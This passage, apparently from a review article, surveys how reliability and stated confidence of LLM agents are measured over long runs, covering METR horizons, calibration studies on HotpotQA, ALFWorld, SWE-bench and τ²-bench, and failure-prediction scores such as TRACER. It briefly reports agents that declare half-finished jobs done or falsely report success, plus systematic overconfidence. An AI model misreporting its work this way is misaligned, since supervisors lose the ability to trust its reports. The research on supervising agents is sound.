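Claude Opus 4.6 has the longest horizon with a usable figure, at 11 hours 59 minutes. The 95% interval runs from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Leaving out the tasks METR has published cuts the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

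The suite is running out of tasks that the best agents fail. It has none longer than 30 hours, and METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Constant, falling and rising hazards would differ most in practice on the longest tasks, so newer models have made it harder to tell from this suite which one fits.

METR's tasks are also fairly forgiving. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's acknowledgement that very few of them are "punishing", meaning that a single mistake is seldom fatal. Real work may be harder. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reports that the length of tasks AI could handle with 80% success inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

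### Failures at particular stages

In all these curves the hazard changes smoothly, but an agent may face most of its risk at a few points, such as when it chooses an approach or decides that the work is finished. Chen and colleagues describe agents that lose track of an earlier decision or declare a half-finished job done. The second failure can occur only when the agent decides to stop, however many safe steps came before. In Bachmann and Nagarajan's path-finding task, by contrast, the model failed at its first real choice, and the remaining steps were easy.

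Pooling tasks hides such clusters because the risky points come at different times in different tasks. To find them, someone has to read the trajectories and decide when each failure happened, and that decision can move a cluster from one end of the run to the other. Hu and colleagues, for example, described a failed Sweetgreen order whose cause was at step 3, but a supervisor watching for a false report would have dated the failure to step 43.

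## How stated confidence changes over a run: question answering and household tasks

METR's scores are available only after a run ends, but someone supervising an agent needs an estimate of trajectory reliability while the agent is still working. The easiest way to get one is to ask the agent how likely the current step is to be right, or how likely the whole task is to succeed. Lin and colleagues asked agents for both estimates at every step, in runs of up to 50 steps, and found that one can be too high while the other is too low. They also explained why good estimates for single steps don't add up to a good estimate for the whole run.

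### Calibrated steps, miscalibrated runs

Suppose a task has two steps that must both succeed. Each step succeeds half the time, and the agent always states 50% confidence, so its step confidence is perfectly calibrated. The prefix product after both steps is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

The true figure could still be 1/2 or 0. For example, a single hidden coin toss might decide both steps. The task then succeeds half the time if both steps succeed on heads and fail on tails, but never if the first step succeeds only on heads and the second only on tails. The agent's step confidence is equally well calibrated in both cases, so checking its calibration wouldn't show which one applies.

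For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂, the probability that both succeed is

P(both) = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes. In the coin example this comes to 1/4 + ρ/4, which is 1/2 when ρ is 1 and 0 when ρ is −1. The simple product is right only when ρ is 0. In agents, the correlation is more likely to be positive, since one early misunderstanding can spoil several steps.

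The exact figure comes from the hazards, provided that a failed step can't be repaired:

R = q₁ · q₂ · … · q_T

Here R is the probability that the task succeeds, and q_k is one minus the hazard at step k, so it counts only runs with no earlier failure. When both steps succeed on heads, q₁ is 1/2 and q₂ is 1. The simple product goes wrong because it uses p_k, the success rate of step k across all runs, including those that have already failed. The difference between the two rates is

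q_k − p_k = ρ_k · √(p_k(1 − p_k)) · √((1 − R_{k−1}) / R_{k−1})

R_{k−1} is the probability of a clean record before step k, and ρ_k is the correlation between having a clean record and getting step k right. Suppose that the agent gets step k right in 90% of runs, that half of the runs have a clean record, and that the correlation is 0.2:

0.2 × √(0.9 × 0.1) × √(0.5 / 0.5) = 0.06

So the agent succeeds at this step 96% of the time when its record contains no errors. For the overall rate to be 90%, it must succeed only 84% of the time when its record contains an error. Even a correlation of 0.2 therefore means that the agent fails four times as often after an error, 16% of the time instead of 4%.

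The last factor in the formula grows as clean runs become rarer. With a correlation of 0.1, the conditional success rate is 93% when half the runs are clean and 99% when a tenth are. The simple product can therefore have its largest error in long runs.

### Two opposite errors in the prefix product

The prefix product has two errors that can partly cancel. It multiplies the agent's stated confidences instead of its true success rates, so overconfidence makes it too high. Positive dependence between steps makes it too low, because an agent that has made no mistakes so far is more likely to get the next step right than its overall success rate suggests.

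Lin and colleagues measured both on chains of four unrelated questions, which they gave to Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024. A chain succeeded only if all four answers were right. They ran 150 chains in each of four conditions, with maths problems or trivia questions, and with the four questions in one shared context or in separate ones. These are the results for maths problems in a shared context:

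| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Product of stated confidences | 0.840 |
| Product of true step accuracies | 0.372 |
| Share of chains that succeeded | 0.420 |

Overconfidence raised the estimate by 0.468 and ignoring dependence lowered it by 0.048, so nearly all of the error in this case came from the step confidences. A simple statistical correction that ignored dependence removed most of the error in all four conditions.

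The questions were unrelated, so the researchers expected errors to be mostly independent. Only the condition in the table had a clearly positive correlation between errors (0.089), and that could be due to chance because they tested four conditions. The steps of a real agent run depend on each other much more.

All these formulas assume that a failed step ruins the task. If the agent can repair mistakes, R is only the probability that no step fails, and the task may succeed more often.

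One way around this is to count a step as a success whenever it leaves the task achievable. The product of conditional success rates is then exact, even with repairs. In the second coin example, the first step would now fail on heads too, because the second step would then be bound to fail. The agent's 50% would no longer be calibrated, and the paradox would disappear. But to label steps this way, someone has to know whether any route to success remains, which is almost as hard as estimating trajectory reliability.

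A simpler method is to ask the agent to forecast how the whole task will turn out, then compare the forecast with the final outcome. This works whether or not the agent repairs its mistakes.

### Three hundred HotpotQA questions

HotpotQA is a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. Lin and colleagues gave 300 of them to an agent built on Qwen2.5-32B. The agent had at most six steps per question, and could look up an article by title or submit an answer. At each step it stated its confidence in the current action and its *task forecast*, the probability that its final answer would be right. A *checkpoint* is a point where the researchers compared a forecast with the outcome. The 300 runs contained 954 checkpoints, and the agent answered 65.7% of the questions correctly.

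| Step | Runs that reached it | Mean task forecast | Share that succeeded | Signed gap | Signed gap after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 49.0% | 65.7% | −0.166 | −0.072 |
| 2 | 299 | 63.4% | 65.9% | −0.025 | −0.027 |
| 3 | 256 | 84.2% | 68.0% | +0.163 | +0.014 |
| 4 | 55 | 62.4% | 34.5% | +0.278 | +0.263 |
| 5 | 29 | 55.9% | 27.6% | +0.283 | +0.316 |
| 6 | 15 | 45.3% | 13.3% | +0.320 | +0.414 |

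The agent was underconfident at step 1 and very overconfident by step 6. Rising forecasts explain only the first part of this change. By step 3, the agent was already overconfident because its mean forecast had risen from 49% to 84%, while the success rate had hardly changed because most runs were still going.

After step 3, the mean forecast fell, but the success rate fell further. Of the 201 runs that ended at step 3, 77% succeeded. The 55 runs that continued were a harder group, and only 19 of them (35%) succeeded.

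The agent was overconfident from the start in these 55 long runs, so the larger gaps at steps 4 to 6 don't show that it became more overconfident within any one run. Lin and colleagues also grouped the checkpoints by the fraction of the run completed. The first quarter contained only the opening steps of those 55 runs, and the forecasts there were too high, even though forecasts at step 1 were too low on average across all runs.

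Late overconfidence is a problem for a supervisor whatever its cause. The mean forecast was nearly the same at step 2 (63%) and step 4 (62%), but runs at step 2 succeeded almost twice as often. A supervisor that knows a run has reached step 4 therefore can't treat a 62% forecast as it would at step 2.

### Why pooling hides the drift

Lin and colleagues propose a measure called *trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error*, or checkpoint calibration error for short. It pools every task forecast from every run and calculates the ordinary ECE, comparing each forecast with the final outcome of its run. The HotpotQA agent's checkpoint calibration error was 0.125.

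This figure doesn't show the drift because it groups a 60% forecast at step 1 with a 60% forecast at step 5, so underconfidence in one can cancel overconfidence in the other. The mean signed gap over all 954 checkpoints is only about +0.01.

Calculating the ECE separately for each step doesn't reliably reveal the drift either, because ECE tends to be too high in small groups. The worst step had an ECE of 0.289, 2.3 times the pooled figure, but a simulated forecaster with perfect calibration at every step had a median ratio of 2.2. The calculation also excluded steps 5 and 6, where the signed gaps were largest, because they had fewer than 30 checkpoints each.

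The signed gap is a difference between two averages, so estimating it takes less data. It rose from −0.096 over steps 1 and 2 to +0.286 over steps 4 to 6, an increase of 0.381 (95% interval 0.248 to 0.505). The researchers calculated the interval by resampling whole runs, because all the checkpoints in a run share one outcome and so aren't independent evidence.

They then tried to recalibrate the forecasts with a single correction, learned from the pooled data, that replaces each stated figure with one closer to the observed success rate. The checkpoint calibration error fell to 0.028, close to the ideal of zero, but the last column of the table shows that the gap at step 4 barely changed and the gaps at steps 5 and 6 grew.

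A single correction changes a 63% forecast by the same amount at every step, although that forecast is about right at step 2 and far too high at step 4. The correction fits the early steps because 855 of the 954 checkpoints come from steps 1 to 3. A correction that also used the step number could adjust early and late forecasts differently, but fitting it would require many more long runs.

Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment on the same 300 questions with Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger commercial model from Google. It answered 71.7% correctly but was overconfident at every step. Its checkpoint calibration error was about twice as high, at 0.248, and its signed gap rose from +0.245 early in the runs to +0.608 late. The late figure comes from only 13 checkpoints because this model usually finished within three steps.

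### Household tasks with up to 50 steps

Most HotpotQA runs were too short for much dependence to build up. ALFWorld, the text-based household simulation, allows longer runs, which Lin and colleagues limited to 50 steps. They had Qwen3.5-9B play 134 different games about four times each. They also used an older model, Llama-3.1-8B, and analysed 416 of its 512 planned runs, dropping the rest because of a technical problem with the simulation's planner.

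The planner also provided the step labels. It can list the remaining actions from any point in a game, and the length of that list serves as the distance to the goal. A step counted as right if it did not increase that distance.

With this label, Qwen's step accuracies multiplied to 0.490 over 20 steps, but the share of runs without an error by then was 0.622. At 50 steps, the figures were 0.139 and 0.274. The product was too low in both cases, as the theory predicts when steps are positively correlated.

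Part of this correlation arises because some games are harder than others, the same mixing effect as in METR's suite. To remove this effect, the researchers compared runs of the same game. Qwen's correlation between getting a step right and having made no earlier mistakes fell from 0.079 to 0.035, and Llama's was too close to zero to distinguish from chance.

The correlation was much higher with a stricter label that required progress towards the goal, at 0.395 for Qwen and 0.265 for Llama. So how strongly errors cluster depends heavily on what counts as an error. As with the ALFWorld failures that Sinha and colleagues examined, we can't tell from these runs how much of the clustering is due to self-conditioning.

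The first label is lenient because an agent can wander around the house without getting any closer to finishing the task and still never take a wrong step. Judging from Lin and colleagues' figures, about one in five of Qwen's runs without a wrong step still failed.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Task success rate | 51.4% | 31.7% |
| Mean length of a run, in steps | 33.5 | 38.3 |
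| Signed gap of task forecast, steps 1–10 | −0.117 | +0.301 |
| Signed gap of task forecast, steps 41–50 | +0.420 | +0.832 |
| Signed gap of step confidence, early | −0.225 | −0.107 |
| Signed gap of step confidence, late | −0.311 | −0.133 |

In the last ten steps, both agents greatly overestimated their chance of finishing the task, though they had too little confidence in their next action throughout the run. A supervisor who checked only one of these estimates would not have learned whether the other was accurate.

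The stated confidence in each step may look too low partly because the label is so lenient that about 96% of Llama's steps count as right. With a stricter label, the same confidence figures might be too high.

Overconfidence late in a run is again partly due to which runs remain. Agents took an average of 16 steps on the easiest type of task and succeeded 97% of the time, while on the hardest type they took 46 steps and succeeded 14% of the time. Most runs still going at step 41 eventually failed, and the agents didn't lower their forecasts enough to reflect this.

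### What followed the first error

According to the step labels, the first wrong step came on average about a third of the way through Qwen's runs and a fifth of the way through Llama's. At that step, Qwen's mean confidence in its action was 86% and Llama's was 84%, so a supervisor who intervened only when confidence was low would have missed most of these errors.

In about 60% of the runs with an error, the agent later got as close to the goal as it had been before the error. But only 10% of Qwen's runs with an error succeeded, and 8% of Llama's. When the first error came early, success fell to 3% for Qwen and 6% for Llama.

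Lin and colleagues conclude that these runs failed because the agent used up its steps undoing the damage. This is plausible, but harder games probably produce both more errors and more failures, so the errors may not have caused the failures. Lin and colleagues did not test their explanation directly by rerunning the failed games with a higher step limit.

### A step counter as a baseline

An agent's forecast is useful only if it is better than what a supervisor could work out without asking the agent. Lin and colleagues therefore fitted a very simple baseline that predicts success only from the number of steps taken so far. The table compares this baseline with the agents' own forecasts. Lower calibration error and higher AUROC are better.

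| Estimate | HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B: error | AUROC | ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B: error | AUROC | ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B: error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task forecast | 0.125 | 0.591 | 0.209 | 0.533 | 0.650 | 0.293 |
| Task forecast, recalibrated | 0.028 | 0.588 | 0.008 | 0.549 | under 0.001 | 0.498 |
| Prefix product | 0.084 | 0.630 | 0.193 | 0.732 | 0.093 | 0.662 |
| Step counter | 0.046 | 0.562 | 0.021 | 0.755 | 0.009 | 0.768 |

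On HotpotQA, the task forecast ranked runs slightly better than the step counter and was worse calibrated, but neither difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The prefix product's advantage in ranking was still significant after the correction. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the counter ranked runs no better than chance because nearly all of them were about the same length. The model's own confidence figures ranked runs better, but their calibration error was more than 0.2 higher than the counter's.

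On ALFWorld, the step counter clearly beat the task forecast on both measures. Failed runs usually continue to the step limit and successful ones stop early, so the number of steps alone helps predict whether a run succeeds. The prefix product shrinks with every step, so it also reflects the length of the run, which may explain why it ranked Qwen's runs about as well as the counter did.

Llama's AUROC of 0.293 is well below chance, so its forecasts were typically higher in runs that failed. Its mean forecast rose from roughly 60% in the first ten steps to over 80% in the last ten, when most of the remaining runs were failures. Forecasts made late in failed runs therefore tended to be higher than those made early in successful ones.

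After recalibration, Llama had the lowest calibration error in the table, but its forecast was nearly useless. The correction can't reverse the order of the stated confidence figures, so it replaced almost all of them with 11%, the share of checkpoints that belonged to successful runs. This share is much lower than Llama's success rate of 31.7% because failed runs are longer and so contain more checkpoints.

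A baseline like this can easily look too good. When Lin and colleagues let the HotpotQA version use each run's total length, its AUROC rose from 0.562 to 0.645. But the total length isn't known until a run ends, and here it revealed much about whether the run succeeded, since 77% of three-step runs succeeded and only 13% of six-step runs did.

### Coding agents with rising and falling confidence

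Studies of coding agents differ on whether stated confidence rises or falls during a run. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) gave ten models 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and asked them after every tool call how likely they were to eventually succeed. Every model was overconfident. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident.

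The Sonnet models' ranking of tasks improved at first and then became worse than at step 1. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve and more slowly on tasks they would fail, so the gap in confidence between the two groups was wider in the middle of a run than at the end. The researchers were surprised that models that reason before answering did no better than the others.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found instead that confidence fell during a run. They used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark in which a typical solution changes several files. A second agent, built on the same model as the first, read the work at three points in each run and estimated the chance of success. Other copies of the model made an estimate before the run began or after seeing the finished code.

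| Model | Actual success | Before the run | 25% of the way | 50% | 75% | Finished code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

Claude's average stated confidence went from overconfident to underconfident during the run. The estimates fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed, and Claude's fell slightly more in the successful ones, so the decline doesn't show growing realism. GPT's average came closer to its true success rate, but its AUROC stayed near 0.53, so its lower estimates were no better at predicting which runs would fail.

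These results may differ from those of Barkan and colleagues and of Lin and colleagues for several reasons. Kaddour and colleagues took their readings at fixed fractions of each run, so every point covers the same runs and later points don't contain a larger share of hard ones. Their estimates also came from a separate reader, whose instructions mentioned signs of confusion, while the estimates in the other two studies came from the working agent itself. The models and tasks also differed, so none of these explanations is established.

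In the last column, the agent that judged the finished code saw the task and the code but not the run, and was much more confident than the one that had read three quarters of the work. In one case, an agent gave a task a 45% chance of success before the run because the correct name of a browser setting would be hard to know without documentation. The agent that reviewed the finished code found it plausible and gave it 82%, but the code failed. For all three models, the estimates made before the run ranked tasks slightly better than those made afterwards, though 100 tasks are too few to establish this.

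Asking the reviewer to look for bugs lowered its estimates. With GPT, the estimates fell by almost the same amount for good and bad code, so the request corrected only the average estimate. With Claude and Gemini, they fell more for bad code, but this difference could be due to chance.

### Search results, code and known outcomes

The information an agent receives during a run can also push its confidence in the wrong direction. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, without tools, with tools, and after reinforcement learning to use them. They compared the confidence each version stated alongside its final answer on questions that all three got wrong. On HotpotQA, mean confidence in these wrong answers rose from 86% without a search tool to 91% with one, and to 97% after training. On a set of maths problems where the tool ran Python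 code, it fell from 97% to 91% and then 89%.

Xuan and colleagues suggest that search results contain enough loosely relevant material to make a wrong answer look well supported, while code can produce an error message or an obviously wrong number. But the search tasks were factual questions and the code tasks were mathematics, so the type of question may explain some of the difference. Even in the better case, confidence in wrong answers was 89%.

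This is consistent with the first three steps of Lin and colleagues' HotpotQA runs, in which the agent's forecast rose by 35 percentage points. In *Thesis Proposal*, Mao (2026) plans to track confidence separately for each type of action, such as retrieval and computation, but has not yet run the agent experiments.

Clear feedback about outcomes may help more. In another experiment by Barkan and colleagues, models received nine coding jobs in a row and could accept or decline each one. They earned a dollar for each job they solved and lost a dollar for each one they failed, and the researchers chose the jobs so that each model could solve half of them. Earlier jobs and their results stayed in the context, but at the ninth job every model still predicted a success rate above 50%.

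Some models nevertheless made better decisions. By the fifth job, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted only about half of the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 barely changed and roughly broke even. Sonnet's stated probabilities fell much less than its acceptance rate, which Barkan and colleagues interpret as a sign of risk aversion.

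## Uncertainty signals in customer-service conversations on τ²-bench

The agents in the previous section learned about their tasks from an encyclopedia, a simulated house or a code repository. A customer-service agent also depends on a customer, who knows things that aren't in any database and may answer vaguely or press the wrong button. Much of the agent's work is asking questions, so customer service is a good setting for testing whether a confidence score reflects what the agent learns from the answers.

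*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of customer-service conversations in which a second language model plays the customer. The agent works for an airline, an online shop or a phone company. It has to follow a written policy and has tools that read or change the company's database. In the phone company's tasks, known as the telecom domain, the customer also has 15 tools that read the state of a simulated phone and 15 that change it.

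The researchers built the telecom tasks from small faults. Each fault has a function that creates it (for example, by switching on airplane mode), one or more actions that repair it, and a check on the final state. Combining the faults gives 2,285 tasks, from which the researchers chose a balanced set of 114. A program checks the final state to decide whether a task succeeded, so an agent gets no credit for telling the customer the problem is solved.

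Agents scored around 20 percentage points lower when they had to guide a customer than when they could operate the phone themselves. The simulated customer also makes mistakes. Its error rate was 16% in telecom (6% critical), compared with 40% (12% critical) in the retail tasks of an earlier version. Some failures are therefore the customer's fault, and a measure of the agent's uncertainty may not be able to predict them.

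### A phone without mobile data

The following invented conversation shows how a telecom task with two faults could go. The two functions named in it are from the benchmark.

1. The customer writes that mobile data isn't working. The agent asks who is calling, and the customer gives an ID.
2. The agent calls `get_customer_by_id`, which returns the customer's record.
3. The agent asks the customer to look at the phone's status bar. The customer does so and reports that airplane mode is on.
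4. At the agent's request, the customer turns airplane mode off. Mobile data still doesn't work.
5. The agent asks where the customer is and learns that the customer is abroad. It calls `enable_roaming`, which allows the phone to use foreign networks.
6. The customer tries again and reports that mobile data works. A program checks the final state and marks the run as a success.

The agent's uncertainty should fall in the first three steps, because each answer rules something out. It may well rise at step 4, because the agent had a good explanation for the fault and now knows that there is at least one more. As in the tiger problem, an agent that becomes less certain after an unexpected observation may be updating correctly.

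At step 5, the customer's answer should lower the agent's uncertainty, but the call to `enable_roaming` shouldn't lower it much further, because the call changes the company's records and only the test at step 6 shows whether the phone works. A confident paragraph of reasoning between two steps shouldn't lower uncertainty either, because it contains no new observation.

### A sum of action and observation uncertainty

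Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, proposed a general formula for the uncertainty of a whole run:

U(run) = U(start) + Σ_t [U(a_t | E_{t−1}, o_{t−1}) + U(o_t | a_t, E_t)]

U(start) covers the task and the customer's opening message. E_t is the state of the environment after action t, including the conversation so far and the database contents. The agent can see the database only through its tools. The first term in the brackets is the uncertainty of the agent's action, and the second is the uncertainty of the reply or tool output that follows.

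The formula comes from the rule for multiplying probabilities. The probability of a whole run is the product of the probabilities of every action and observation, each given what came before it. If U is the *surprisal*, −log₂ of a probability, the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The same formula holds for entropy, which is the average surprisal.

Neither term can be negative, so the sum never falls, even when the agent learns something useful. The telecom database has four customers. If each is equally likely to be calling, the agent's uncertainty about the caller is 2 bits before it asks for an ID. Any particular ID has a probability of 1/4, so the answer adds 2 bits to the sum, even though the agent's uncertainty about the caller drops to zero. An agent that confidently picked an account without asking would have a total 2 bits lower, but it would pick the wrong account three times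 out of four.

The sum correctly measures how hard the whole conversation was to predict, but not how uncertain the agent should be about solving the customer's problem. Researchers often divide it by the number of steps so that a long run doesn't get a high score just for being long. This average can fall during a run, but it treats doubt about which question to ask the same as doubt about which account to change.

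### Information gating

Oh and colleagues suggest subtracting what the agent learns. In their proposal, called *information gating*, the contribution of step t depends on the type of action:

- If the action seeks information and has a basis in the facts so far, the step contributes −I(o_t; o₀ | the rest of the conversation).
- Otherwise, it contributes U(a_t) + U(o_t), as before.

Here o₀ is the customer's opening message and I is the *mutual information*, another name for expected information gain. Looking up a record and asking the customer a question count as seeking information, but reasoning, changing the database and reporting a result do not. A separate check looks for invented facts, such as a tool call containing an ID that came from neither the customer nor the database. In the example, the lookup and the question about the ID would lower the total, and the call to `enable_roaming`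 would raise it.

The proposal is a prototype, and Oh and colleagues report no test of it. Mutual information is hard to estimate, particularly for free text. The opening message is also a doubtful reference point. Learning that airplane mode is on may identify the phone's problem but add little information about the words "I cannot use mobile data".

Another weakness is that every well-founded question lowers the total, even if the answer misleads the agent. In experiments by Xuan and colleagues, search results made an agent more confident in wrong answers. Lin and colleagues point out that a wrong search result can shape later decisions once the agent has confidently accepted it.

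### Results for GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5

Oh and colleagues tested three existing scores by running two models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 2025 and the large open model Kimi-K2.5, once on each of the 114 retail and 114 telecom tasks. Kimi-K2.5 also played the customer in every run. The scores were the surprisal of the agent's tokens, the entropy of its token probabilities, and its verbalized confidence that its current action was right. The researchers averaged each score over the run, and the table shows how well these averages separated failed runs from successful ones.

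| Model and domain | Success rate | AUROC, surprisal | AUROC, entropy | AUROC, verbalized confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, retail | 50.9% | 0.597 | 0.580 | 0.575 |
| GPT-4.1, telecom | 51.7% | 0.624 | 0.611 | 0.685 |
| Kimi-K2.5, retail | 44.7% | 0.469 | 0.468 | 0.523 |
| Kimi-K2.5, telecom | 96.5% | 0.645 | 0.664 | 0.580 |

The scores had a statistically significant correlation with success only for GPT-4.1 on telecom. Kimi-K2.5 failed only four telecom tasks, so one more failure could change its AUROC there a lot. The results also depend on which model simulates the customer. GPT-4.1 solved only 34% of telecom tasks in the experiments by Barres and colleagues, who must have used a different simulated customer because Kimi-K2.5 did not exist yet.

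Oh and colleagues then plotted the average uncertainty of the agent's actions over the course of a run, separately for successes and failures. The two curves overlapped too much to tell the groups apart, either during the run or at the end. In telecom, uncertainty late in the run fell more sharply in failed runs than in successful ones, so falling uncertainty would have been a misleading sign of progress.

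Easy runs finishing early could explain the late overconfidence that Lin and colleagues found, but not this fall, because these curves measure time as a fraction of each run. Oh and colleagues attribute the fall to averaging that ignores what kind of action the agent is taking. Stuck agents also tend to repeat themselves, and repeated text is easy for a model to predict, so low surprisal may reflect only this repetition. Neither explanation has direct evidence yet.

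### The agent's estimate of what the customer will write

All three scores leave out the second term of the formula, the uncertainty of observations. One way to estimate it is to use the agent's model to calculate the probability of the customer's messages. Oh and colleagues compared these estimates with the probabilities that the customer's model had calculated when it wrote the messages, and the two generally differed greatly.

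One reason is that the two models have different information. The customer's model has instructions that describe the problem and the customer, including the customer's ID, so that part of its message is almost certain, whereas the agent has four candidates. A gap should therefore appear even when the same model plays both parts.

Without information identifying the caller, 2 bits is the right uncertainty for the agent, so this part of the gap isn't necessarily a mistake. But token probabilities also depend on wording, so the agent's model may assign a low probability to a message even when it assigns a high probability to the content. This problem is likely to be worse with human customers, because people write differently from language models. There would also be no true probabilities to compare the estimates with.

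Oh and colleagues got closer in many cases by telling a separate model to act as an impartial observer and predict the next message or tool result. This requires running a second model over every conversation.

### Which scores for single answers carry over

In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) tested a much wider range of scores on five models, from Qwen2.5-7B to the larger MiniMax-M3. They used all three τ²-bench domains and a separate set of 200 tool-use tasks. For each task, they recorded one main run and three more with some randomness in the choice of tokens, then tried to predict from the scores whether the main run had succeeded. They calculated all the scores from completed runs.

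The researchers adapted the three usual sources of confidence. For token probabilities, they scored each action from its tokens, then combined the action scores using methods such as taking the average, the lowest value, or only the first or last action. For self-assessment, the model read the transcript up to its final action and judged whether it had succeeded. In the version called *P(True)*, the score is the probability that the model gives to the word "true". For agreement between repeated samples, they compared the main run with three extra runs of the same task. One of these measures, the *trajectory equivalence rate*, is the share of extra runs that a judge model considers to have reached the same outcome as the main run.

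The table gives the average AUROC over the 15 combinations of model and τ²-bench domain. The averages for P(True) and for the number of turns come from the individual results that Bouchard and Chauhan published.

| Score | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities, best single way of combining them | 0.53 |
| P(True) | 0.59 |
| Number of turns, where fewer predicts success | 0.66 |
| Trajectory equivalence rate | 0.68 |

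As in Lin and colleagues' household tasks, a simple count of turns is a strong baseline. On average, it did better than token probabilities and P(True), and almost as well as a measure that requires three extra runs. However, it can't give an early warning because it uses the run's total length. Individual results also varied widely. The count scored 0.83 for Qwen2.5-7B on telecom but 0.40 for gpt-4o-mini in the same domain.

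Token probabilities were especially erratic. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom, the average probability of the agent's actions had an AUROC of 0.73, but the probability of the first action alone had an AUROC of 0.23. Of 240 results for token probabilities, 91 were below chance. Small samples can explain many of these, but in 21 cases, 15 of them on telecom, the whole 95% interval was below 0.5, which means greater confidence was associated with failure.

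Self-assessment worked best on the separate tool-use tasks, where P(True) had an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.85 for every model. On airline tasks, its AUROC ranged from 0.23 to 0.66. Self-assessment takes only one extra reading of the transcript, but an organisation would have to test it on its own model and tasks before relying on it.

### Agreement between failed runs

Agreement between repeated runs is informative because successful runs tend to reach the same outcome. When two runs of a τ²-bench task both succeeded, the judge found the same outcome in 95% of pairs, compared with 22% when only one succeeded. The figure was 40% when both failed, because an agent often fails the same way twice.

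This makes agreement misleading for an agent that usually fails. On telecom, gpt-4o-mini succeeded in only 11% of its runs, so the judge was mostly comparing one failure with another, and the trajectory equivalence rate had an AUROC of 0.34.

Bouchard and Chauhan also tried a version that needs no extra conversations. At 647 points in gpt-4o-mini's airline runs, they kept the history fixed and asked the model five times for its next action, without carrying it out. The model chose the same action as before 92% of the time on average, and agreement predicted success with an AUROC of at most 0.59. This result is uncertain because the sample had only 12 successful runs, but it fits the earlier point that samples drawn from the same history share any mistake in it, while full repeats start from the beginning and can avoid the mistake.

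Full repeats are practical with a simulated customer. A company can't ask a real one to have the same conversation four times.

### TRACER and the worst moments of a run

If failures come from a few bad moments, an average over the whole run will dilute them. Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, therefore designed a score that looks for critical moments and gives most weight to the worst steps. It combines four signals:

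- **Surprisal, U_t.** This is the average surprisal of the words in a message, leaving out numbers, very common words and words that the model found easy to predict.
- **Repetition, D_rep.** This compares the agent's message with its recent ones by multiplying similarity in meaning by the share of words in common. An agent going through a list of flights writes messages with similar meanings but different details, so it scores lower than an agent in a loop.
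- **Tool mismatch, D_tool.** This is the difference in meaning between a tool call and its output.
- **Customer mismatch, D_user.** This is the difference in meaning between the agent's message and the customer's reply.

The risk of step t is the largest of the signals that apply to it, after weighting:

r_t = max(U_t, α·D_rep, β·D_tool, γ·D_user)

The score for the run combines the worst step with the average of the worst few:

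score = (1 − w) · (mean risk of the worst share k of steps) + w · (highest risk)

Suppose one run has 20 steps, 18 with a risk of 0.2 and two with a risk of 0.9, and another has a risk of 0.3 at every step. The plain averages are 0.27 and 0.30, so the second run looks slightly worse. If k is 10%, TRACER scores the first run 0.9 and the second 0.3, whatever the value of w.

Tayebati and colleagues tested TRACER with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini on all three domains. It had the highest AUROC in all nine combinations of model and domain, from 0.67 to 0.81. Its average was 0.73, compared with 0.61 for semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated samples differ in meaning, and 0.51 for the agents' self-reported confidence. TRACER's average fell to 0.65 when it used only the agent's signals and to 0.60 when it used only the customer's.

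The maximum in the formula for r_t seems to matter less than the signals themselves. When the researchers added the four signals together at each step, the average AUROC was still 0.70.

### Doubts about the early warnings

Tayebati and colleagues also report that TRACER can warn of a failure early. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, its score crossed an alarm threshold within the first 20% of the run in 68% of failed airline tasks and 97% of failed retail and telecom tasks. Semantic entropy did so in 56% of failed airline tasks, 66% of failed retail tasks and 82% of failed telecom tasks.

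These percentages count only failed runs, so they don't show how often the alarm would go off in successful ones. An alarm that sounded at the start of every conversation would score 100%. On retail, TRACER's AUROC for this model was 0.67, so a threshold low enough to catch nearly all failures would probably also flag many successful runs.

TRACER's lead over other scores may be partly due to tuning. It has five adjustable numbers, which the researchers chose using some of the tasks, in domains with only 50 to 115 tasks each. They also did not include the number of turns among the scores they compared. A longer run has more chances to contain one very risky step, so TRACER's score may partly reflect length.

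The paper proves that TRACER's score can give an upper limit on the probability of failure, assuming that the true hazard at each step is never more than a fixed multiple of r_t. Hidden errors can break this assumption. When Gemini CLI moved Gupta's files to the wrong place, the command was standard and there was no loop, so none of the four signals would necessarily have been high. TRACER is better suited to failures that are visible in the conversation, such as an agent repeatedly asking the same question.

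### Different results from the same benchmark

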